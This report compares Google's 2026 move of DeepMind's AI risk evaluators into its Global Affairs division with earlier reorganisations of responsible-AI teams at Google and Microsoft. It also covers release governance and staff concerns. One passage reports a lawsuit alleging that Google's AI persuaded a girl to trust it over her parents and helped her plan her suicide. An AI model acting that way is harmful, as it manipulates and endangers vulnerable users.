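# Google's 2026 transfer of its AI risk evaluators, compared with earlier restructurings of safety and ethics teams at technology companies

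## What Google changed in August and September 2026

Google DeepMind is the laboratory that builds Gemini, the AI models behind Google's chatbot and the AI answers in its search engine. In the summer of 2026, it included the AI responsibility team, about 90 people under DeepMind vice-president Helen King who tested those models for risks. In late August, the Wall Street Journal reported that Google was about to move the whole team from the laboratory to Global Affairs, the division that handles legal matters, compliance, lobbying and public policy. Some members of the team objected, but Google said the move would strengthen its safety work.

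Microsoft, OpenAI, Facebook and Twitter have also rearranged or cut staff who did this kind of work, and Google had moved its responsible-AI researchers before. Such reorganisations can take several forms. A *transfer*, which is what Google planned in August 2026, moves a whole team to another division. A *split* divides a team among several divisions. A *dissolution* ends the team, and the company reassigns or dismisses its members.

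A transfer changes a team's *reporting line*, the chain of managers it answers to, but can leave its people and tasks the same. Those managers set the team's budget, priorities and promotions, so testers may run the same tests as before for managers who want different things from them. How much that matters depends on what the testers do and who acts on their results.

### What the team did

Risk evaluation means testing a model, usually before release, for abilities or behaviour that could cause serious harm. Two of the team's tasks are public through the Journal's story and *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, a summary of that story by the free-expression group Blueprint for Free Speech. The team tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks, and studied how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects.

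Google has published rules for the first of these tasks. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of a document that first appeared in 2024, sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and how it responds when it finds them. One group of dangers is CBRN: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The tester wants to know how much "uplift" a model gives, meaning how much further somebody with low to medium resources would get towards an attack with the model than with no generative AI at all. Testers work this out on chosen scenarios and compare the result with two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, a Tracked Capability Level, if it creates a material risk of attacks that do significant harm. It reaches the higher one, a Critical Capability Level, if the extra harm to be expected is severe. (Where "significant" stops and "severe" starts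 is anybody's guess. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a member of the research group GovAI, lists this among the document's weaknesses.)

In rough outline, staff run what Google DeepMind calls early warning evaluations before first releasing a new frontier model outside the company. They try to give the model the extra software and computing time that a determined user might give it, because a model tested alone can look weaker than a system later built around it. They also set an alert threshold a little below each Critical Capability Level, so that a model approaching that level triggers a response before the next round of tests. For later versions, staff first judge whether the model's abilities have grown enough to need a new assessment. They look at checkpoints, which are versions saved during development, and at factors such as the model's size, origins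 and general benchmark scores.

The evaluators therefore work while development continues, and someone has to know what the developers have just changed. Google's Framework does not name the teams responsible for these steps. Drecksler (2026) reports that the AI responsibility team runs the CBRN tests in *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team*, another summary of the Journal's story.

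The Framework has no threshold for psychological effects. Its closest category is "harmful manipulation", the ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically in high-stakes settings. Google DeepMind marks that level as exploratory and treats it as a misuse risk, in which somebody deliberately turns the model on others. It doesn't cover a chatbot that makes a troubled user worse without anyone intending it. Google does count such effects among its concerns. *Progress Report* (2026), its yearly account of responsible AI work, lists users' mental wellbeing as a research priority in the same sentence as CBRN risks. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* describes a lawsuit over this kind of harm, in which North Carolina parents allege that Google's AI persuaded their daughter to trust it over her parents and counsellors and helped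 her plan her suicide. But without a threshold, a worrying result in this area triggers no action under the Framework. It can influence a release only through other reviews, and its influence probably depends a good deal on the standing of the people who bring it.

### Who decides on a release

Evaluators supply results, and other people decide what to do about them. Under the Framework, a model that reaches no threshold poses an acceptable risk and can go ahead. If a model reaches a CBRN threshold, Google adds safeguards, such as account monitoring or further training to refuse dangerous requests. Staff then assess the *residual risk*, the danger that remains with the safeguards in place. At a Critical Capability Level, they must also write a safety case, a checkable argument that the severe risk has been reduced to an acceptable level. Google may release the model outside the company only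 after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the residual risk. For CBRN, Google may continue developing the model and using it internally without that acceptance.

This leaves reviewers a lot of room for judgement. They may consider how wide the release will be, how often people have tried such misuse in the past, and whether a competitor's public model is just as capable and less well guarded. In that last case, Google reckons that its own release adds little danger. Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". Because the thresholds don't settle everything mechanically, it might matter who employs the testers.

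Google does not identify the "appropriate governance function" in the Framework. The governance section is one short paragraph that mentions clearly allocated responsibilities, legal, compliance and safety reviews, and escalation procedures. The GovAI analyst objects that readers cannot learn from it who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. Google DeepMind (2025) was no more specific a year earlier, when it announced version 2.0 and assigned the review of safety cases to "the appropriate corporate governance body". Google could therefore move its evaluators to another division without changing its published rules.

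Other documents name the actual bodies. According to Google's February 2026 report, model launches go to Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, "which approves model releases", while products built on the models pass through separate reviews. The forum therefore seems most likely to make the decision, though the report does not connect it with the Framework's wording. The report also describes an AGI Futures Council of senior managers and board members of Alphabet, Google's parent company. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. The council makes recommendations on long-term risks and opportunities but does not approve launches.

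In March 2026, Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page listed two more councils. The AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, deals with extreme risks from future systems. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews the laboratory's research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI principles and advises the teams behind them. Its chairs at the time were Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, and Helen King.

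Besides leading a team of testers, King co-chaired a review group inside the laboratory, and a chair can raise a problem without first going through several managers. It is unclear from the accounts of the transfer whether she will keep that role from Global Affairs, which may matter as much to the evaluators' influence as the name of their new division.

### From August 5 to early September

The transfer came at the end of a month of leadership changes. On August 5, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, published *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, which contained the messages they had just sent to DeepMind's staff. Hassabis gave up day-to-day management of DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over as head, reporting to Pichai, and became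 responsible for Gemini's development, frontier research and the Gemini app. Jeff Dean, one of Google's best-known engineers, was leaving after 27 years to start a company.

A Google spokesperson said the two moves announced that day were unrelated, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). A former Google employee predicted that more talent would leave. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, placed the restructuring in the context of model delays and a series of prominent departures. Pichai's message was mostly about speed ("We have to accelerate all this work"). Neither he nor Hassabis mentioned the AI responsibility team.

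About three weeks later, an internal email told staff that the team would move. Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal saw the email and posts on an internal message board, and by August 27 other outlets were repeating the story. Blueprint for Free Speech dated the move to the following week and called it part of a broader integration of DeepMind with the rest of Google. *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026), from the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES, likewise placed it within a wider reorganisation in early September. The dates are consistent with the transfer being the new leadership's first act, but integration on this scale may well have been in preparation before August 5, and no evidence settles the matter.

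Google kept some of its safety work in DeepMind, including the research groups that some of King's staff tried to join. Daily News' *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*, an unsigned digest and the weakest of these sources, reports that teams working on model behaviour, privacy and security would also stay. If that is right, the transfer separated the people who test for CBRN risks and psychological effects from colleagues who work on how the models behave. Their work is closely linked, since training teams often have to fix what testers find.

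All these accounts date from just before the move and describe it as planned. No later coverage confirms that it happened on schedule or reports that Google called it off. Google had already told its staff, turned down requests for exceptions and defended the decision to the press, so the move probably went ahead.

### The reporting line before and after

While the team was in DeepMind, it reported up through the head of the laboratory to Pichai. Hassabis was head until August 5, and Kavukcuoglu was head for the few weeks after. Under the plan, the team reports up to the head of Global Affairs instead of the head of the laboratory. The top of the reporting chain is reasonably clear, but the size of the change depends on the management levels in between, which are unclear.

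Stanford's *Tom Lue*, an undated biography, describes him as "VP of Frontier AI Global Affairs at Google DeepMind", in charge of the laboratory's legal, public policy and "frontier AI safety & governance" teams. He was previously DeepMind's general counsel. So before the transfer, at least some of DeepMind's safety staff already shared a boss with its lawyers and policy staff, and that boss already had "Global Affairs" in his title.

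The biography does not make clear whether King's team reported to Lue. "Frontier AI safety & governance" could well describe the people who run CBRN tests, or it could describe a smaller group that writes rules such as the Framework. If King reported to Lue, the evaluators had already been working under a policy executive for some time, and the transfer moved an existing arrangement from the laboratory to the parent company, which would be a smaller change than the headlines suggested. If she reported to Ibrahim, with whom she chaired the council, or directly to the head of DeepMind, the change would be much bigger, because the team moved in one step from research and operations managers to policy managers.

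On either reading, the evaluators have a different executive at the top of their reporting line. Kavukcuoglu has to release Gemini models, while the head of Global Affairs has to protect Google's position with governments and the public. Both have reasons, though different ones, to prefer reassuring results from a risk evaluation. People in fields outside AI have long argued about which kind of superior does less damage to an inspector's judgement.

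### What the staff feared and what Google promised

Blueprint for Free Speech reports that the team feared their research would be less free in a division that lobbies for the company, and that they would be less able to detect threats. They also expected to see less of what Gemini's developers were doing, so they might not know which research questions to ask. DIGITIMES adds that their concerns extended to cybersecurity threats in new models. According to Drecksler, staff raised these objections with their managers. Some asked to move to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, and Google refused.

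The fear about access is easier to specify than the fear about independence. Under the Framework, the decision to reassess an updated model depends on somebody noticing that the update matters. A formal right to test each model is less useful to an evaluator who hears about a change late or doesn't know that a checkpoint exists. Access is also easier for Google to fix, by guaranteeing it across the divisional boundary. Pressure from a new manager, however, might be visible only in which studies the team starts or how it words a conclusion.

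Google denied that its safety programmes would suffer. It told the Journal that many of its teams work on safety, and that grouping the responsibility teams more closely would give them more influence over the safety of its models and products. In April 2024, it had given nearly the opposite reason for moving responsible-AI teams into DeepMind, writing in *Building for our AI future* that it wanted them "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Both aims are sensible, but they are in tension, and the 2026 statement does not address what the team loses by moving away from the developers. The only specific assurance in the open summaries, reported by Daily News, is that the team would keep its access to DeepMind's machines. This access matters because large evaluations are expensive to run, but it does not keep the team informed about what the developers are doing.

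The public account rests on an email and some message-board posts seen by one newspaper, the Journal. Other articles repeat its story and add no independent support. This hardly matters for the plan itself, because Google defended the move and did not deny it. It matters more for the staff's opinions, because contented people seldom post about such things and nobody outside the company can tell whether five or seventy of the 90 members were worried. Their fears were also predictions, made before anybody had worked under the new arrangement.

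In November the Washington Post reported that many DeepMind contracts forbid staff to criticise the company, even after they leave. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that dozens of employees joined an internal discussion of the clause. One employee told the Post that its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". According to The A.V. Club, Google replied that it has always encouraged open dialogue about safety and does not plan to enforce the clause against people who have left. Google has started to leave the clause out of new contracts but has not changed the old ones.

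## Google's earlier moves of its responsible-AI teams, 2020 to 2024

Between 2021 and 2024 Google moved or merged its responsible-AI staff at least four times. Two of the teams had similar names. *Responsible AI* was a research organisation that studied fairness, training data and how people use AI, and built tools for other engineers. *Responsible Innovation*, or RESIN, reviewed planned products and research against Google's AI Principles, the ethical rules it adopted in 2018. When Marian Croak and Jen Gennai (2023) published *Responsible AI*, a post on the company's progress, Croak signed for the research organisation and Gennai for Responsible Innovation.

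### The Ethical AI team under Marian Croak

The research organisation grew out of a crisis in Google's Ethical AI team, which Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell jointly led. Gebru was best known for showing that facial-recognition systems identify white people more accurately than Black people. In late 2020 she clashed with executives over a paper that criticised large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots. They wanted her to retract it or remove the Google authors' names. In early December Gebru announced that Google had fired her by email, but Google maintained that it had accepted her resignation. Google locked Mitchell out of its network in January 2021 and dismissed her in February.

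On February 18, 2021, Google put Ethical AI and several fairness teams under Croak, an engineering vice-president who had overseen the reliability of its sites. A Bloomberg report in Fortune (2021) described the change as an attempt to steady the groups after months of chaos. Croak said in a video that researchers disagreed bitterly about what fairness and safety meant, and that she wanted them to argue more diplomatically.

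The teams stayed in research, but Megan Kacholia, the manager who had dismissed Gebru, no longer oversaw them. This was a real concession to the people who had just demanded new leadership, though the teams remained under Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI work, to whom Croak reported.

In May 2021 Croak promised to double the organisation to 200 people, which implies that it had about 100, but she gave no timetable. Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022) reported that Google would not give a headcount. Alex Hanna, a senior researcher who had left in February 2022 to join Gebru's new institute, told Tech Brew that the doubling "definitely hasn't happened". Croak replied that the teams were still growing. Both statements can be true, because the teams could have grown without doubling. Hanna was not a neutral source, but Google could have settled the question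 by giving a headcount.

Tulsee Doshi, the organisation's head of product, told Tech Brew that the merger had given five or six teams one set of leaders, more visibility higher up and better lines of communication. The teams could turn a research idea such as the model card, a document describing how a model performs and where it fails, into a tool for the whole company. Hanna thought none of this had widened what the organisation was allowed to do.

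Blake Lemoine, an engineer still at Google, thought the company was on the whole "heading in the right direction", but said that Search, Ads and YouTube had no obligation to ask his organisation for an ethics review. Its staff had to persuade product managers that ethics would make the product better, and if they failed, the managers carried on without them. YouTube and the Safe Search team did ask for reviews, which Lemoine attributed to the customer complaints they get when something goes wrong. Being based in research had given the ethics staff colleagues who understood their work but little influence over what Google released.

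Google and its former staff also disagreed about how free the researchers were. Google wrote in its *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* that after "a prominent researcher left" it had made its review of research papers more consistent and transparent, and had appointed specialists to handle sensitive departures. Hanna said that the process was still arbitrary and that a paper's reception depended heavily on which reviewer it got. In 2022, Google declined to say whether it had changed the process, although it had already announced the change in print.

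### Responsible Innovation and its reviews

RESIN was more closely connected to products. According to WinBuzzer, the team handled daily operations and made the initial assessments. Kent Walker, Google's senior vice-president for global affairs, described its role in the review system when the company had completed its first 100 reviews. Walker, who was in charge of lobbying and legal matters, was therefore speaking publicly for the reviews long before the reviewers joined his division.

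Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) gives the fullest description of their method. When a product or research team asked for a review, the reviewers looked for possible harms using a list built from hundreds of earlier cases. They judged how severe, likely and frequent each harm would be, which gave them the *inherent risk*, the danger before any safeguards. They also considered the harm of not launching, for instance when a medical tool could help doctors find a disease. They then matched the risks to possible remedies and approved the project, approved it with recommendations or asked for a more thorough rework.

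One such review led Google to restrict Imagen, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. The reviewers saw that a tool able to draw people could produce deepfakes, pornography and insulting stereotypes, so Google blocked all pictures of people, even in internal tests. The testers were disappointed, particularly because competitors' models had no such limit. Researchers then generated 20,000 artificial faces to test whether existing software could identify the photorealistic ones. It could, so Google allowed pictures of people as long as no face looked like a photograph. Google still didn't release Imagen to the public, partly because the model tended to draw people with lighter skin and to show men and women in stereotypical jobs.

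Google chose this example for its annual report, and companies usually leave reviews that managers ignored out of such reports. Even so, the example includes a restriction that annoyed users and took up researchers' time, and a decision not to release a model that competitors could match. LaMDA, a conversational model that Google was opening to outsiders in stages, went through eleven reviews. In 2022 the central team carried out hundreds of reviews, some of them for Search, Ads, YouTube and the Assistant.

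### Into the compliance office

In 2022 Google enlarged the RESIN team and moved it into the Office of Compliance and Integrity, the compliance unit of Global Affairs. Google said the reason was "more centralized governance across all Google product areas" and called the move a milestone. This is the closest precedent for the 2026 transfer because an entire team that judged AI risks moved into the same division, and Google presented the move as a way to extend the team's reach.

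A compliance office tries to keep a company within the law, but plenty of harm is legal. Reviewers who work there may gradually spend more of their time on what could get Google fined or sued, and less on what could hurt people without much danger to Google. Google's own documents show some signs of a shift in that direction. In 2022 the reviewers adopted a new method of assessing risk, which borrowed from the compliance office and from enterprise risk management, the system large firms use to track threats to their business. They also aligned it with coming American and European rules. A year later, Google said in its *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) that it was folding AI reviews further into enterprise risk management, and that it now checked early product designs against legal requirements, forthcoming laws, technical standards and the AI Principles.

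But compliance teams have a power that Lemoine's colleagues lacked, since managers cannot simply decline to obey the law. After the move, the reviews covered more projects. Google reported more than 500 reviews in 2023, more than twice as many as the year before, and wrote that it now reviewed all its generative AI projects, meaning those that produce text, images or other content. In 2022 it had written of product teams requesting reviews. If the newer description is accurate, a review that many teams could choose had become mandatory for a large class of projects.

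The count of five hundred reviews a year, or about ten a week, is hard to interpret because nobody outside Google knows how many people shared the work or how long a typical review took. Google was also adding generative AI to one product after another in 2023, so the number of reviews would have risen sharply wherever the reviewers sat in the company. Google also mentioned "first-line reviews". In risk management, the first line is normally the business unit that takes on the risk, so some of the growth may have come from product staff checking their own projects.

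Google also changed its position on images of people. By the end of 2023, its reviewers had weighed the danger of deepfakes and misinformation from photorealistic images against their usefulness to small businesses and other creators, and had agreed to make the technology available with strict testing and filters. The compliance office may not have caused this change, since the filters had improved, competitors had been offering such images for some time, and Google's researchers had started relaxing the Imagen rule early in internal testing. The change is equally consistent with a team that had become more accommodating and one that had learnt how to control the risk.

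### The split of January 2024

In January 2024 Gennai, RESIN's founder, left her post as its leader. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* reports that about 90% of her team moved to trust and safety, the staff who write and enforce Google's rules against abuse of its services. Some employees doubted that Google could still keep its promise to develop AI responsibly.

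Trust and safety was also part of Global Affairs, so most of RESIN's reviewers stayed in the same division under the same top executive. But they lost their founder and their separate identity, and joined a much larger group with many other duties. This differs from the loss that King's staff feared in 2026, because a team can move far across a company and still remain a team, with a leader whose job depends on its work.

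Google had foreshadowed the split in its report on 2023, writing that it was working to "integrate and expand" its AI Principles operations "across different functions". It may well have sincerely intended to expand them, given how many products needed a review. Spreading a specialist team across functions is a reasonable way to handle a large workload, but it can also let a company wind the team down without announcing it.

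The reviews continued in some form. In April 2024 Pichai told staff that Google was standardising its launch requirements for AI features. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025), with a foreword by Laurie Richardson, the vice-president for trust and safety, described the process more fully. The requirements for an application depended on its users and on what it could produce. An app for minors, for example, might need parental controls. Executives "with expertise in responsible AI" examined the test results, safeguards and risks before deciding on a launch. By February 2026, Google was describing expert reviews of its AI launches "guided by our AI Principles".

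It is much less certain that these are the same reviews under another name. A list of requirements works well for familiar problems, but the Imagen case was unfamiliar, and the reviewers helped by noticing a danger and holding up the project until somebody had investigated it. An executive who reads test results just before launch gets involved later, when a delay is more disruptive. However, a launch requirement applies to every team, including those that would not have asked for a consultation.

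Google also changed which numbers it published. Its 2023 report gave the total number of AI Principles reviews. The headline results page of its 2025 report lists more than 300 research papers, $120 million for AI education and 19,000 security professionals who had taken a self-assessment, but no total for reviews. The same report mentions more than 150 red-teaming exercises, in which testers try to make a product misbehave, and Google counted more than 350 for 2025 alone. This is consistent with a shift from discussing whether and how to build a product to testing it once it exists. Red-teaming is valuable and produces firmer evidence than discussion, but it begins after someone has decided to make the product.

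Google also updated its AI Principles in February 2025. Until then, they had listed four kinds of application that the company would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Google described the new version under three themes: bold innovation, responsible development and collaboration. A 2026 review "guided by our AI Principles" therefore used a different text from the one RESIN had applied, so a comparison of the two periods has to account for the new rules as well as the new reporting line.

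### The move to DeepMind in April 2024

Three months after the RESIN split, Pichai announced on Google's blog that the Responsible AI teams in Google Research would join Google DeepMind. He added that "other responsibility teams" had recently moved to trust and safety, where the company was investing more in testing. Those teams very probably included RESIN's reviewers. Pichai gave no headcount for either group.

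Google said it moved the Responsible AI teams to DeepMind to keep them close to the building of its large models, which it was concentrating there. Pichai also expected clearer accountability and a better flow of information between models, products and users. The researchers had more or less followed the engineers, who were leaving Google Research in the same reorganisation. If the researchers had stayed, they would have been studying models that another division was building.

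The move addressed one of the complaints from 2022. Baker, an engineer who had left with Hanna, told Tech Brew that there was a push to keep the work as pure research that led to no concrete changes in products. People who sit with the developers can at least suggest a change while it is still easy to make. But Baker had also complained that Google could dismiss the whole team at any time, and moving the team between divisions could not change that.

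### Whether Google's two reasons can both hold

In 2024 Google wanted its responsible-AI researchers close to the people who build the models, but in 2026 it wanted its responsibility teams close to one another. The simplest explanation is that the two moves concerned different work. Pichai had already divided the staff by task in 2024, sending researchers to DeepMind and other responsibility teams to a trust and safety department that did more and more testing. King's group tested models, so on this view the 2026 transfer completed the division by bringing the testers together in Global Affairs while safety researchers stayed in the laboratory.

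Putting trust and safety and DeepMind's responsibility work in one division could prevent gaps in testing. A dangerous answer can come from the model, the product around it or a gap between their safeguards, and two departments that test separately may each assume that the other has covered the gap. The two sides were already publishing together months before the transfer. Richardson and King (2026) jointly presented Google's yearly account, *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*, one for trust and safety and the other for responsibility at DeepMind.

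Testing for CBRN risks benefits more than other testing from being done near the developers. A test of whether a new model helps somebody make a pathogen has to happen before release, on the right version and with the right tools attached, whereas a study of fairness in image datasets can take a year and still be useful. If closeness was a good enough reason to move researchers into DeepMind in 2024, it was an even better reason to leave these evaluators there. The distinction between research and testing explains why Google might group its teams as it did, but it doesn't explain why the 2024 argument for closeness should no longer apply to the evaluators.

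In February 2026, while King's team was still inside DeepMind, Google described its responsible-AI work as "fully embedded" in research and product development. Google could argue that if developers now routinely send every important version to the evaluators, it matters little which division employs them. But the description was of an arrangement Google was about to end, and the staff who feared losing sight of Gemini's development evidently didn't think that routine would be enough.

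Both moves were also small parts of reorganisations that Google made mainly for other reasons. Pichai said the 2024 changes were meant "to simplify decisions and help us work better and faster", and his August 2026 message was again about speed. In 2024 the responsibility researchers moved to DeepMind along with the model builders. In 2026 Google was integrating DeepMind with the rest of the company, and the evaluators went to the division where most of their counterparts already worked. Perhaps Google never had a settled principle of keeping responsibility staff close to either developers or other testers, and gave each as the reason for their placement once it had decided the larger plan. That would explain the reversal even if everyone involved was sincere.

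So the two reasons can both hold if the evaluators keep, in practice, the access that the 2024 move was meant to provide. If they don't, Google's 2026 transfer has given up access that the company said in 2024 it needed.

### Whether the same people moved twice

Some of King's staff may have gone through both moves. Croak (2023) wrote in *Google Research, 2022 & beyond* as the head of a Responsible AI organisation inside Google Research, whose Responsible AI teams joined DeepMind fifteen months later. King was DeepMind's vice-president for responsibility by February 2026, so her department would be a logical place for them.

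King's team studied how people interact with chatbots, and this work may have grown out of similar work at Google before the 2024 move. In 2023 Google tested Bard, Gemini's predecessor, for situations in which users might mistake it for a human, and worked with the polling company Gallup on how people respond to humanlike technology. The work on biological risks seems to have had other origins. While developing AlphaFold 3, a May 2024 model that predicts the structures of molecules, DeepMind consulted more than 50 outside experts, and a council of senior staff reviewed the resulting safety assessment. That work must have begun well before Croak's former teams arrived.

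The team therefore most likely combined people from Google Research with people who had always been at DeepMind. Google would have moved those from Google Research towards the developers in April 2024 and away from them less than two and a half years later. Neither Pichai's note nor the public accounts of the 2026 transfer name enough people or sub-teams to confirm this mix.

### What would have happened without the moves

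RESIN's history doesn't show whether moving to Global Affairs helped or harmed the team, because no one knows what it would have become elsewhere. Critics of the 2026 transfer can point out that RESIN entered Global Affairs in 2022 and had lost its leader and its separate existence by early 2024, while defenders can reply that it did more than twice as many reviews in its one full year there. These dates and figures are reliable, because company posts are good evidence of when a team moved and what reason the company gave, and former employees have confirmed much of the rest. But the rush to generative AI would have brought RESIN more projects, and more pressure to approve them, in any division.

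The closest available comparison is the Responsible AI organisation, which stayed in Google Research through the same rush. Google moved it too, only three months after breaking up RESIN. This suggests that the company's wider plans influenced the timing more than either team's division did, though the comparison covers only two teams, and they did different work.

Staff accounts cannot fill the gap. Hanna and Baker had left, and Lemoine was on paid leave by the time his interview appeared, so reporters heard mostly from people with a reason to talk. Croak and Doshi were speaking for an organisation they ran. A yearly count of the launches that reviewers delayed, changed or stopped would be more useful than any of these opinions, especially if it covered the years before and after both 2022 and 2024. The closest Google came to this in 2022 was saying that most projects were approved once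 their teams had followed the reviewers' suggestions.

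## Microsoft's Ethics and Society team and the offices that outlived it

While Google was moving its responsible-AI staff between divisions, Microsoft eliminated its Ethics and Society team, which worked inside the organisation that builds the company's AI products. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* gives the fullest account. The team was largest in 2020, when it had about 30 members, including engineers, designers and philosophers. A reorganisation in October 2022 cut it to about seven. On March 6, 2023, during layoffs of 10,000 people across the company, the remaining members learnt on a video call billed as a "business critical update" that Microsoft was eliminating their team.

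Platformer also obtained audio of a meeting soon after the October reorganisation, in which John Montgomery, a corporate vice-president for AI, explained the decision to the people it affected. That makes the recording better evidence of motive than a press statement. He told them that the pressure from Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, was "very very high" to get OpenAI's newest models to customers as fast as possible, and that much of the team would move elsewhere as a result. One employee asked him to reconsider, citing the harm the company's products could do to society. Montgomery said he didn't think he would, because the pressures hadn't changed.

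He also assured the staff that their team was "evolving" and would not disappear, with the product teams doing more of the work and the central group less. He may well have believed this, since the layoffs that eliminated the team five months later were company-wide. Most of the members who left the team in October moved to other jobs at Microsoft. Those who stayed said they were too few to carry out their plans.

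### From principles to products

Microsoft has six AI principles, including fairness, transparency and accountability. The Office of Responsible AI, which was separate from the Ethics and Society team, turns them into company rules. But a designer working on an image generator can't tell from the principle of fairness alone whether users should be able to request images in the style of a living artist. A former member of Ethics and Society told Platformer that people would read the office's principles and not know how to apply them. The team explained what the principles meant for a given product and wrote new rules where the company had none. It also designed a role-playing game, Judgment Call, in which product designers imagined the harm their product might do while they could still change it.

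In 2022 the team wrote a memo about the risks of Bing Image Creator, which uses OpenAI's DALL-E system to make pictures from written descriptions. Testers had found that a prompt containing only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, produced images "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works". The team warned that this could harm the artists and bring Microsoft bad publicity. They also questioned OpenAI's new terms of service, which gave users full ownership of the images they made, even those that closely copied somebody's work.

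The team suggested blocking the names of living artists in prompts and creating a marketplace that would offer an artist's own work to anyone who searched for their name. According to employees, Microsoft did neither and launched the tool in a handful of countries in October 2022. Microsoft said that it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns, and that the memo had led to further work by its responsible AI staff. Both accounts could be true if Microsoft made other changes, but Platformer does not report what Microsoft changed.

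The memo was specific enough for an engineer to act on, unlike most statements of AI ethics. Its case rested largely on the danger to Microsoft's brand, much as Google's ethics researchers had to persuade product managers that ethics would improve the product. Its main recommendations had failed before the March layoffs, and the tool launched in the same month as the first big cut. The team seems to have been good at spotting problems but unable to delay a release, so Microsoft lost a source of advice when it ended the team, but probably not a veto.

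### What the headcounts leave out

Microsoft responded to the news in March 2023 by saying it had increased the number of people responsible for putting its AI principles into practice. In May, Microsoft's *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023) put the total at nearly 350 people working on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. Natasha Crampton, the head of the Office of Responsible AI, wrote that the company had invested in the team behind its Azure OpenAI Service, which sells access to OpenAI's models, and had moved members of Ethics and Society into user research and design teams. It then wound down the remainder, which "affected seven people". In her view, no single team could have done all the responsible AI work. Microsoft had copied its approach to privacy and security, where every large division has its own people responsible for the rules.

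Crampton and Platformer agree on the main facts, and seven people are a small loss compared with 129. Crampton argued for spreading specialists out, the opposite of Google's 2026 argument for grouping them together. Either arrangement could help, depending on what the specialists can do when a product manager disagrees with them.

Nobody can tell that from a headcount, because responsible AI was only part of the job for some 220 of the 350 people, and some of them worked in sales. A specialist inside a product team may also answer to the manager who wants to launch the product. The Responsible AI Council oversees the whole programme. Its chairs in 2023 were Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Kevin Scott, one of the two executives whom Montgomery had named as the source of the pressure for speed. Scott was senior enough to order a delay but had a strong reason not to want one.

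Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, published on September 1, 2026, a few days after the news about Google's evaluators, lists the same two men as leaders of the council. Its section on people and processes describes quarterly council meetings, senior managers in charge of each division's compliance, and "champions" who help product groups follow the rules. According to the report, 99% of employees completed a conduct course that covers responsible AI. The report does not include a headcount to compare with Crampton's 350.

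### The office's place in the company

Microsoft founded its Office of Responsible AI in 2019. According to the UN Global Compact's short biography *Natasha Crampton*, the office governs Microsoft's approach to responsible AI and contributes to the discussion of new laws. Crampton was previously lead counsel to the Aether Committee, which advises Microsoft on responsible AI.

In a memo to Microsoft's Corporate, External, and Legal Affairs department (CELA), Smith (2021) moved the responsible AI team from another group in the department to one under the chief privacy officer, alongside digital safety and accessibility compliance. CELA also contained Microsoft's lawyers and the government affairs teams that dealt with Washington, Europe and the United Nations. Smith expected a wave of technology regulation and wanted the company to be ready before the laws arrived. CELA would work with regulators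 and coordinate the response, while engineers took direct responsibility for much of the work.

Microsoft had placed its responsible AI office in a department much like Google's Global Affairs a year before Google moved its Responsible Innovation reviewers, and five years before the planned transfer of Helen King's evaluators. Microsoft's office is more like the reviewers than King's team, because it writes rules and reviews risky uses, whereas King's team tests models. At Microsoft, much of the testing falls to product teams and a central AI Red Team, which works independently of product teams, according to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). Microsoft's experience is therefore limited evidence of what happens when testers move into a department that lobbies.

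The office's current place in the company is less certain. Crampton reported directly to Smith in May 2023. Hutson and Crampton (2025) signed *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* as the heads of the Trusted Technology Group and of responsible AI, respectively. Teresa Hutson had led a different group in Smith's department in 2021. All this is consistent with the office staying under Smith, but a shared byline is weak evidence of who reports to whom.

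### Who does the team's work now

Some of the work continued. The Office of Responsible AI still writes the rules, and the Red Team ran 67 operations in 2024 and more than 100 in 2025. Aether's position is harder to judge. Microsoft listed it in 2025 among the groups doing critical work on AI risks, but the 2026 description of the governance structure does not mention it. The omission may be an editing decision, since that description mostly covers the council and the champions.

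Other Microsoft staff also now do work similar to the team's specialty, which was turning principles into product changes. Policy staff, engineers and researchers jointly maintain guidance that translates the company's rules into engineering instructions. In 2025 the Office of Responsible AI launched an Emerging Technologies programme, whose work is very close to creating rules where there were none. It deals with new abilities that formal policy does not yet cover, such as an AI system's memory of past conversations.

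Microsoft gives examples of the results from Copilot Cowork, an AI agent that can send emails and arrange meetings. The agent must get the user's permission before it sends or changes anything, unless the user's original instructions already gave it. It also will not assess an individual employee's performance. Microsoft chose these examples itself, but they are real design decisions of the kind Ethics and Society used to press for.

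Bing Image Creator allows a more direct comparison. It now offers MAI-Image-2, a model Microsoft built itself, and the 2026 report describes the safety work on this model and its predecessor in some detail. Staff first tested the earlier model without filters, then added filters for prompts and pictures and attacked it again. They noticed that a harmless request, such as "people jumping on a trampoline", could produce pictures of children even when the user hadn't asked for them. They tightened the filter, accepting that it would block some innocent images too. For MAI-Image-2, they also checked more than 2,000 pictures by hand.

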